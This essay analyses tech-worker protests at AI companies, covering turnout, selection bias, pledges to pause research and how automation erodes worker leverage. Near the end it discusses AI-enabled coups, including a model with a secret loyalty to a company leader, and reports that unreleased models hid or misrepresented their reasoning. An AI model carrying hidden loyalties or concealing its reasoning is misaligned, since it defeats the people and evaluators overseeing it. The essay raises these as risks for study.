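Amazon's low turnout is surprising, because signing was anonymous and thousands of corporate staff had just learned that they might lose their jobs. Fortune (2020) reported that more than 8,000 Amazon employees had signed a letter about climate change in 2019. The layoffs may have frightened people more than they angered them. Combining so many causes probably lowered turnout too. If 60 percent of the staff support each of three demands, and their views on each are independent, only about 22 percent support all three.

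The petition at Meta against keystroke logging asked for much less and won a partial concession. A company loses no customers by letting staff switch off a tool. Giving staff a say over layoffs would take a decision away from managers. Microsoft also sells the AI tools its employees complain about, so excusing employees from using them could embarrass its sales staff.

### The cases side by side

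The table below covers the main disputes in which staff asked their own company for something, and leaves out letters to governments. "Outside pressure" means pressure from the press, customers, investors, politicians or campaigners. The ratings are judgements, and some of the shares are estimates.

| Case | Share taking part | Cost of taking part | Pivotal workers | Outside pressure | Rival ready to take the work | Outcome |
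| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Maven, 2018 | About 5% | Low | Doubtful | Strong | Yes | Partial concession, later partly reversed |
| Google, Dragonfly, 2018 | About 1% | Medium | Doubtful | Strong | Not applicable | Full concession |
| Google, walkout, 2018 | About 20% | Low | No | Strong | Not applicable | Partial concession |
| Amazon, Rekognition, 2018 | About 0.1% | Low | No | Medium | Yes | No change until 2020 |
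| Microsoft, HoloLens, 2019 | About 0.2% | Low | No | Weak | Unclear | No change |
| Google, Gebru, 2020 | About 2% | Low | No | Medium | Not applicable | Partial concession at most |
| Google, Nimbus, 2021–24 | Under 0.1% | High | No | Medium | Unclear | No change |
| OpenAI, Altman, 2023 | 97% | Low | Yes | Strong | Not applicable | Full concession on Altman, partial on the board |
| OpenAI, exit terms, 2024 | A few former staff | High | No | Strong | Not applicable | Nearly full concession |
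| Microsoft, Israeli military, 2024–25 | Unknown | High | No | Strong | Yes | Partial concession |
| Amazon, workplace AI, 2025 | 0.07% | Low | No | Weak | Not applicable | No change |
| OpenAI, Pentagon contract, 2026 | About 1% | Low | Doubtful | Strong | Yes | Partial concession |
| Google, classified work, 2026 | About 0.5% | Low | Doubtful | Weak | Yes | No change |
| Meta, keystroke logging, 2026 | Over 1,500 people | Low | No | Medium | Not applicable | Partial concession |
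| Microsoft, workplace AI, 2026 | Unknown | Low | No | Weak | Not applicable | No change so far |

The companies conceded something in all seven cases with strong outside pressure, and in only two of the other eight. This agrees with King's findings on boycotts. But anyone rating these cases already knows how they ended, and may remember the press coverage as heavier where the company gave in. The protesters also created some of the outside pressure themselves, since several of these disputes became news because staff revolted.

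Size looks important too. Every protest known to have involved about 1 percent of the staff or more won at least something, if the small promise after Gebru's dismissal counts. Most of the smaller ones won nothing. But the large protests usually also had strong outside pressure, so the table can't show whether size or outside pressure mattered.

Three companies conceded even though a competitor was ready to take the work, and two in the same position didn't. Only one case clearly involved pivotal workers, so these cases provide the weakest test of the condition that is most important in the cost model.

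Adding more cases of this kind would help only slowly. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and there are only 15 cases. Six of those cases happened at Google, where managers and organisers had both learned from the earlier disputes, so they aren't independent tests.

### Protests that nobody recorded

All these collections include only protests that somebody outside the company heard about. They miss a petition that gets 12 signatures on an internal message board and goes no further, or a letter that its organisers decide not to send. These omissions could matter a lot, because on the British government's petition site, which kept every petition, more than 99 percent fell short of even the lower target.

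When failed protests go unreported, protest looks more successful than it is. The missing failures can also reverse a comparison between large and small protests. Suppose there are 100 large protests, of which 30 succeed, and the press reports all 100. There are also 1,000 small protests, of which 50 succeed. The press reports all 50 small successes, because they make good stories, but only one in ten of the small failures.

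| | Large protests | Small protests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Took place | 100 | 1,000 |
| Succeeded | 30 | 50 |
| True success rate | 30% | 5% |
| Reported | 100 | 145 |
| Success rate among those reported | 30% | 34% |

A researcher working from news reports would conclude that small protests succeed slightly more often than large ones, when large ones are really six times as likely to succeed. This is a reason to be wary of generalizing from the dispute over OpenAI's exit terms, where a few people with a document beat the company. If other former employees tried the same thing and no journalist covered it, researchers would not know to count them.

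Some successes go unrecorded as well. Archives of protests omit the researcher who talked managers out of identifying faces, as well as plans that managers quietly dropped. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the recorded one.

### Why a rising count doesn't prove a cascade

When many signatures arrive over a weekend, it is hard to tell whether each signer is encouraging the next or all of them are reacting to the same news. The economist Charles Manski called this the reflection problem in 1993. He compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move together and trying to work out which one is causing the movement.

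The invented company of 1,000 shows the difficulty. Its letter grew from 20 names to 80, then 200, then 450, because each group was waiting for the one before to sign. At a second imagined company, nobody cares what colleagues do, and people sign when they learn about the contract. Twenty sign on Monday, 60 more on Tuesday, another 120 on Wednesday, and 250 on Thursday, when the contract reaches the evening news. The daily totals are the same at both companies, but if managers hid the list of names, the letter would stop at 20 in the first and still reach 450 in the second.

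A little algebra shows why measuring the effect of the news doesn't help. Let m be the share of staff who sign, a the share who would sign with no news and no influence from others, and n equal 1 if a news story has appeared and 0 if it hasn't. The story directly adds δ to the share, and β measures how strongly people respond to one another's signatures. Then

m = a + βm + δn

which, as long as β is below 1, gives

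m = (a + δn) / (1 − β)

The story therefore raises the share who sign by δ/(1 − β). If it directly persuades 2 percent of the staff and β is 0.8, the total rises by 10 percentage points. The total also rises by 10 points if people ignore each other (β = 0) and the story directly persuades 10 percent, so someone who sees only the total can't tell which happened.

Colleagues also resemble each other. People who join a safety team tend to worry about safety, so a cluster of signatures from one team may reflect who works there rather than who influenced whom. Companies may also act alike without influencing each other. Boag and colleagues describe the companies that rejected a Muslim registry as falling like dominoes, but they all saw the same headlines and heard from the same kinds of employees.

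Signatures don't reveal anyone's participation threshold either. If a woman signs when the list has 80 names, her threshold is at most 80. It could be zero if she had only just heard about the letter. To narrow the range, a researcher would have to know that she had seen the list earlier and decided not to sign. If it had 30 names then, her threshold is between 31 and 80, provided nothing else changed her mind in the meantime. Among people who never sign, a researcher can't tell from the data who was waiting for one more name and who would have refused whatever happened.

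The public record is far less detailed than that. For the HoloLens letter, it contains little more than two totals. Truthdig's *Microsoft Workers Demand End to Army Contract in Powerful Letter* reported over 100 signatures on the first day, and the letter ended up with more than 250. For OpenAI's 2023 letter, there are five totals from a single day. Even when organisers have kept the order in which people signed, researchers can't work out thresholds from that order alone.

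### What would settle it

The most useful data would be the exact time of every signature, linked to records of who works with whom and when each person first saw the letter. Researchers could then compare two people in the same office at the same hour, one who had just seen three teammates sign and one who had seen none. If the first was much more likely to sign next, that would be decent evidence of a cascade. It wouldn't be proof, because teammates think alike, so an anonymous survey of everyone's opinion from before the letter existed would also help.

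An experiment would be better. Organisers could show the running total to a randomly chosen half of the staff and hide it from the rest. If 30 percent of the first half signed and 10 percent of the second, seeing the total would account for most of the signatures in the first half. People talk, so some of the second half would learn the total anyway, and the experiment would understate the effect. Organisers may not want to hide their best argument from half of their colleagues.

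To show that protests change companies' decisions, researchers would need a register that lists each protest when it begins, and internal documents from the time. So far such documents have mostly come from leaks and lawsuits, so the disputes that became big are again overrepresented.

The signature data would also be dangerous to keep, because a file showing who signed first and which teammates followed would identify the ringleaders. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" deleted anonymous signers' details for this reason. Employers may already have similar data, since the letters often circulate on company systems, but they have little reason to share it. Organisers could safely publish hourly totals for each large department. McAlevey already advises them to collect something similar by running small tests, such as sticker days, to see which departments turn out before they risk a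 public protest.

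## Worker pressure as a means of making AI safer

Tech workers' protests have changed contracts, exit agreements and, once, a company's board. These changes don't show that protests make AI safer, and people who study AI risk have disagreed for years about whether they do. In 2020 Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tried to explain in *Activism by the AI Community* why AI researchers had been winning, and asked whether they would keep winning.

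### What Belfield expected

Belfield credited the early successes to a shared culture and the shortage of people who could do the work. Belfield's paper opens with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis that there weren't enough researchers to go around, so "researchers individually have a lot of power". Hassabis advised them to use that power by choosing where to work.

Belfield argued that companies couldn't keep running with only a few staff, because their products needed constant maintenance and replacement workers were hard to find. Bad publicity could hurt Google, which depended on the public, more than Palantir, which relied on large clients. AI workers also seemed unusually willing to quit. In a small British survey that Belfield cited, 16 percent of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers. But few AI workers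 belonged to unions, and non-disclosure agreements kept many quiet even after they had left.

Belfield also suggested treating employees as a "veto player", a group that must agree before anything can change. In 2018 managers and the US government may have thought they could settle military AI between themselves, and then found that staff had a say too. The idea fits 2026 badly, because Google agreed to classified military work although about a thousand employees objected, so it evidently didn't need their agreement. Employees can raise a company's disruption cost, but they have a veto only if enough pivotal workers refuse together.

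The paper left open whether the supply of researchers would catch up with demand. Estimates of the talent pool at the time ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. Judging by their pay, the most sought-after researchers are still in short supply. The paper also left open whether the field would stay united as it grew and took in people who hadn't all been to the same small conferences. The letters of 2026 suggest that it has split by issue. OpenAI's staff were more willing to sign "Pacing the Frontier" than February's letter on military AI, while at Google the letter against classified work drew about five times as many names as "Pacing the Frontier" had on its first evening.

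### The case for relying on employees

People who hope AI workers will make AI safer usually start from the shortage of researchers. Lovely, in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, calls researchers an irreplaceable part of the most economically important process in the world, and their labour power one of the main influences on the industry in the absence of legislation. Employees also see problems early because they work with models months before the public does. Most of what outsiders know about the unreleased models that worried staff in November 2026 came from insiders.

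Worker pressure can also work faster than legislation. California's legislature took most of 2024 to pass SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI dropped its exit terms within a week of the first news story. That difference matters a great deal to people who expect superintelligence soon. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date around early 2028 if nobody slows down, and thinks that avoiding a catastrophe may require a pause or a much slower pace within six to twelve months. One of the three approaches Jurkovic recommends is "lab advocacy", which means trying to persuade the companies to slow down without waiting for a government. Outsiders can do this too, but employees have better access.

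The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch argued instead in 2026 that trust in an AI company needs formal oversight backed by its employees. He relies on the union drive at Google DeepMind, and DeepMind's history gives his argument some support. When the founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down an offer from Facebook worth twice as much to them. Google had promised that no military would use their technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any human-level AI they built. According to Lovely, the board met once, in 2015. In 2017 the founders tried to break away, and Google responded by raising pay for them and their staff.

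Alex Turner recounts in his essay for Transformer that Hassabis first wanted safeguards that didn't depend on trusting anyone. Hassabis later chose instead to build "real trust" with Google's leaders, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up. Turner asks what this achieved, since Hassabis was at the table for every contract that Turner objected to.

OpenAI's board had formal power in November 2023 but no staff support, and it lost. The signers of the 2026 military letters, who had some staff support but no formal power, also lost at Google. A body with both formal power and staff support would be harder to ignore, because if managers stopped calling its meetings, they would have to explain why to employees who could stop work. But employees might not want it to do what outsiders think is safe.

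Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that any arrangement inside the industry can restrain it. Karpf criticizes Dario Amodei's proposal for independent monitors, which Amodei compared to banking supervision, and argues that bank supervisors have an effect because a government will impose serious penalties on banks that ignore them. Employees could also penalize a company by refusing to work, but unlike a fine, this would work only if enough of them refused each time.

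Even Lovely, who thinks AI workers have a lot of influence over whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, doesn't expect them to turn the companies away from building AI that replaces people. The cost model leads to the same conclusion, since giving up its main product would be the most expensive concession a frontier lab could make.

### Rivals, departures and shares

The most common objection is that rivals will take over the work. Palantir did so with Project Maven, and a company that slows down for safety may lose its lead to one that cares less about safety. Lovely replies that the rivals' employees also have leverage, and that examples and precedents are powerful. That is true in principle, but in the spring of 2026 staff at the other suppliers didn't stop their employers from signing. The reply works only if people at several companies act at about the same time.

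Another worry is that those who care most will leave. If 30 people on a team of 100 worry about the risks, 20 of them resign, and only two of their replacements share their concern, 12 worried people remain for the next protest. Departures over one issue can also weaken another cause. Biddle stresses that Sofia Liguori left DeepMind over existing military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse, but her resignation also meant one fewer signer of "Pacing the Frontier" inside the company.

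One argument for leaving is that a resignation can prompt colleagues to speak, as Jacob Coxon's did at Anthropic. Another is that staying achieves nothing if the person never uses their position. Turner's question about Hassabis applies equally to a junior researcher who has stayed for years to have influence. That researcher could decide in advance what would make them object openly, and check later whether they did.

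Employees who own shares may also lose money if their company slows down. At OpenAI in 2023, the planned share sale gave staff a reason to side with Altman. But investors don't always punish caution. When Anthropic announced its training delay and 14-day waiting period, its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors might react very differently to a year-long delay. Shares can also help protesters, because employees who have made a few million dollars from them can afford to stop working.

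Worker pressure can also work against safety. The staff letter of November 2023 probably weakened the board's ability to check Altman, and employees whose careers depend on a release could protest against a delay. Supporters can reply that executives face the same temptations and more of them, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. It is a reason to have several independent checks, of which employees would be only one. The risk also makes it important to find out what employees actually think, preferably by secret ballot, before giving them more power.

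### Who gave employees the right to decide?

Nobody elected the workers who protest. Satya Nadella defended keeping the army headset contract in 2019 by appealing to elected institutions. Hassabis made a similar argument to *Time* after Google dropped its weapons pledge, saying that he could no longer take the success of democratic values for granted and that companies needed to work with governments. AI researchers are also a small and very well-paid group, and their views on war or the end of the world may be far from the average voter's.

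Employees are unelected, but so are executives and shareholders, and silencing the staff therefore mostly leaves the decision to another small group. Employees who refuse to do a job also aren't governing anybody. A doctor needs no public mandate to decline to take part in an execution, and an engineer who refuses to work on weapons is in much the same position as long as the company can give the job to someone else.

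The defence that each engineer only made a personal choice gets weaker as engineers become harder to replace and their refusal becomes more effective. If ten people can stop a project that an elected government wants, their refusal decides the matter for everyone.

Whether worker pressure is defensible depends partly on what the workers demand. *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signers, asked the US government to help create the means to slow down, which left the decision with people whom voters can remove. A demand that a company stop hiding a danger also helps voters decide for themselves. Employees who try to settle military policy on their own are harder to defend, even if their policy is better.

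It also matters whether workers protest openly. In the "research strikes" that DeepMind's union organisers were considering, staff would keep making small updates to Gemini so that managers wouldn't notice the strike. That would protect the strikers from dismissal, but nobody outside could see what they were doing, argue with it or tell it apart from poor work. Managers might also stop believing safety staff who report honestly that a problem will take longer to fix.

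### Promises that depend on other promises

If one company's staff can't slow the race alone, they need a way to act with staff at other companies. They could use what economists call an assurance contract, in which people promise to contribute to a shared project only if enough others do too. Crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if the project reaches its target. For protesters, an assurance contract removes the risk of acting first and having nobody follow.

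A pledge that takes effect only if enough people sign doesn't remove the temptation to let others do the work. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract, in which an organiser pays a bonus to everyone who signed if too few people sign. In game theory, a dominant choice is one that is best whatever others do. If the project needs everybody who receives the offer, signing is dominant for anyone who values success more than their contribution, because they collect the bonus if somebody else refuses, and their own promise makes the project succeed if everybody else signs.

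In May 2026 a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, applied the simpler kind of contract to AI research. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge in which each signer would stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed too. It leaves K and N open. The idea was inspired by synthetic biologists who decided to halt their own work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

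The plan would go like this:

1. A survey asks lab employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge, with what N and K, and what is stopping them.
2. If enough would, organisers set up a secure website. Signers give their real names and prove where they work, and the site keeps the names secret.
3. The site publishes a running total for each lab without saying which lab is which, for example 27 at "Org. A" and 98 at "Org. B".
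4. When every lab has reached N, the site publishes the names and the signers stop. They can take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

The suggested labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Requiring all seven answers the objection about rivals, but it also lets any one of them block the plan. If each lab had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it only 21 percent of the time. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise that to 33 percent. (In reality, success at one lab would probably encourage the others, so both figures may be too low.)

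The proposal's defenders can point to one small precedent. In April 2018, 50 researchers promised to boycott the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because they suspected that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Belfield reports that the institute soon clarified that it wouldn't work on such weapons. But the boycotters didn't work there, so they weren't risking their jobs.

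### One researcher's choice

Suppose a researcher thinks a three-month stoppage would cost her $200,000 in lost pay and damage to her career. She would pay up to $500,000 for a stoppage that reached its target. N is 100, and the other labs have already reached it. These figures, like the probabilities below, are invented.

| Colleagues who take part | She walks out with no condition | She stays at work | She signs the pledge | She doesn't sign |
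| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 98 or fewer | −$200,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly 99 | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $0 |
| 100 or more | $300,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 |

She puts the chances of the three rows at 90, 2 and 8 percent. Walking out unconditionally has an expected value of −$150,000, against $40,000 for staying at work, so she would have to be very brave or very angry to do it. Signing the pledge has an expected value of $30,000, against $40,000 for not signing, so the condition cuts the disadvantage of taking part from $190,000 to $10,000.

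She still does slightly better by not signing, because she might get the stoppage without paying for it. In general, signing pays when

p₁(v − c) > p₂c

where p₁ is the chance that her signature is the decisive one, p₂ the chance that the others reach N without her, v what success is worth to her and c what the stoppage costs her. With these figures p₁ has to be more than two-thirds of p₂. If she could see that her lab stood at 99, signing would be an easy choice. The website would hide which lab is which, so she might see a total of 99 and not know whether it was hers.

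Tabarrok's bonus would make up the missing $10,000. Promising each signer $12,000 if the pledge failed would add $10,800 to the expected value of signing. If 500 people signed and the pledge failed, the organisers would owe $6 million. Google's strike fund of 2018, by contrast, would have paid people if they stopped work.

A bonus would work badly for this pledge because nothing legally binds the signers. People could sign, collect the money if the pledge failed and keep working if it succeeded. Companies would also say somebody had bribed their researchers. A sense of having acted on one's beliefs, which Kuran included in his model, may well be worth $10,000 to a worried researcher and costs the organisers nothing.

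### Names, visas and broken promises

The website has to check that each signer works at a lab. The usual way is to send a message to a work email address, but the employer can read that message. According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to do this. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" deleted signers' details afterwards, but the organisers of this proposal couldn't, because they would need the names later. They would have to guard, perhaps for years, a list of people planning to stop work at the world's most valuable AI companies.

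False pledges are harder to prevent, because checking that signers work at the company won't catch them. A manager who wanted to know who had signed could ask loyal employees to sign too. Once the total reached N, the site would publish everybody's name, and the loyal employees would go to work as usual. Organisers could make this harder by accepting only people whom existing signers vouch for, but then more signers would know one another's names.

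Visa rules limit who can take part. Roughly two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the US were educated elsewhere, according to a talent survey cited in the proposal, although some of them are now citizens or permanent residents. Researchers on H-1B visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. If K were three months and the company dismissed them on the first day of the stoppage, they might have to leave the country before it ended. Staying at work and doing only safety research would look less like quitting, but US labour law generally doesn't protect people who refuse part of their job while taking full pay. Researchers in China could face punishment from the state as well as their employer.

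Some signers would change their minds. The proposal lets people revoke a pledge, and anyone who leaves their lab should do so. Revocations just before the trigger would be dangerous because everyone watching the totals would see the numbers fall. Backing out just after the trigger would be worse, because the other signers would already have lost their anonymity. If each signer has an 80 percent chance of keeping the promise, it would take about 135 pledges at a lab to be 95 percent sure that 100 people will stop. A sensible precaution, once the total is high enough, would be to ask all signers privately to confirm their pledges, and to publish the names only if at least N do.

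According to the proposal, even a pledge that never takes effect would be useful, as evidence that researchers won't act and the industry can't regulate itself. Companies would surely conclude instead that their researchers weren't very worried. The preliminary survey would help here, because it includes a question about what stopped people.

### How much time a stoppage could buy

Nobody has published an estimate for a researchers' stoppage, but forecasters have modelled some other ways of slowing AI development. Lifland's median estimate for Anthropic's training delay is two to three days, assuming that the company's other research continues.

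During the delay, staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods, so training of the next model presumably starts later but with better methods. The forecasters think their model slightly understates the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That would slow the research itself, which a calculation about pretraining alone wouldn't include.

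| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research | In force throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated, or 37 days before superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Research continues with the previous model | 126 days before superintelligence |
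| Capabilities research limited to 15 percent of computing power | Starts in January 2027 | About a year before AI begins to improve itself very rapidly |

The figures of 37 and 126 days come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), and the last row comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). They aren't independent checks on Lifland's numbers, because Larsen and Dean published theirs with the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used the project's model. All these delays are uncertain, but their order is plausible, with the shortest delays coming from measures that leave research running.

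A stoppage by researchers would interrupt the research itself, so each week of it should slow progress more than a week without pretraining. But 100 people per lab is a small part of the workforce. If the signers did a tenth of the leading labs' capabilities research and everyone else carried on, a three-month stoppage would delay progress by about nine days. If they did half, the delay would be about six and a half weeks. It could be longer if the signers were especially important to the work, or shorter if colleagues and AI systems covered for them.

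A larger K brings back the problem of rivals. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated in May that the least trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. Such a pause would probably need the Chinese labs too.

Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project thinks making it very small would take many years and probably an international agreement. A stoppage of a few months would be much too short for either, so the delay alone is a poor reason to attempt one. The best reason, given in the proposal, is that it might persuade governments the danger is real. For that purpose, who stops would matter more than for how long, and 50 of the best-known researchers might have more influence than 500 others.

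### When AI does the research

Lovely's title claims that workers' power is near its peak. That power will fall once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, because companies can then replace their most expensive employees with computer chips, and a threat to stop work will do them little harm.

That hadn't happened by the autumn of 2026. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many people the company needs. At the same share, a team that makes 1,000 changes a week would have 880 that need a human. It would need 176 people if each of those took a person a full day, but only 11 if each took half an hour.

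Automation might therefore give the remaining researchers more power for a while, because any one of those 11 would be much harder to do without than one of the 176. A few people can also reach agreement more easily than many can. But managers can break up that agreement more easily too, because they can pay 11 people extraordinarily well, choose them for their loyalty and talk to each of them every week.

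Forecasters now expect even those few to become dispensable much sooner than they used to. Jurkovic expects AI to automate and dramatically accelerate AI research in 2027, citing METR's November report on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) gives 2027 as the likely year for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz also describes many sceptics. Companies might also still need people to check AI systems' work after they no longer need people to do that work.

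If the forecasts are roughly right, employees who save their influence for a more serious moment may wait too long. Managers, however, gain from delay. A company that expects to automate its research by the summer can promise a review in January and let the talks drag on. It would have less reason to stall if a three-month stoppage might let a rival automate first, which is another reason for employees to act well before automation is expected.

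Losing this leverage could also remove a check on people trying to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that such people have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. AI that can do those jobs would remove that protection. Similarly, a leader of an AI company who wanted a model with a secret loyalty to himself would today need engineers to build it and colleagues not to notice. With automated research he might need neither. AI could also help him identify likely objectors by reading employees' messages on company systems.

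Employees could use the leverage they have now to win protections that will last after it is gone. For example, they could push for a requirement that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that staff have, which Amodei has proposed and the AI Futures Project supports. If Karpf is right, this requirement would need legal penalties to have much effect. Evaluators also need staff who are willing to tell them what is going on. If AI systems did most of the research, evaluators would have to get much of their information from those systems. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have already described unreleased models that hide or misrepresent their reasoning.
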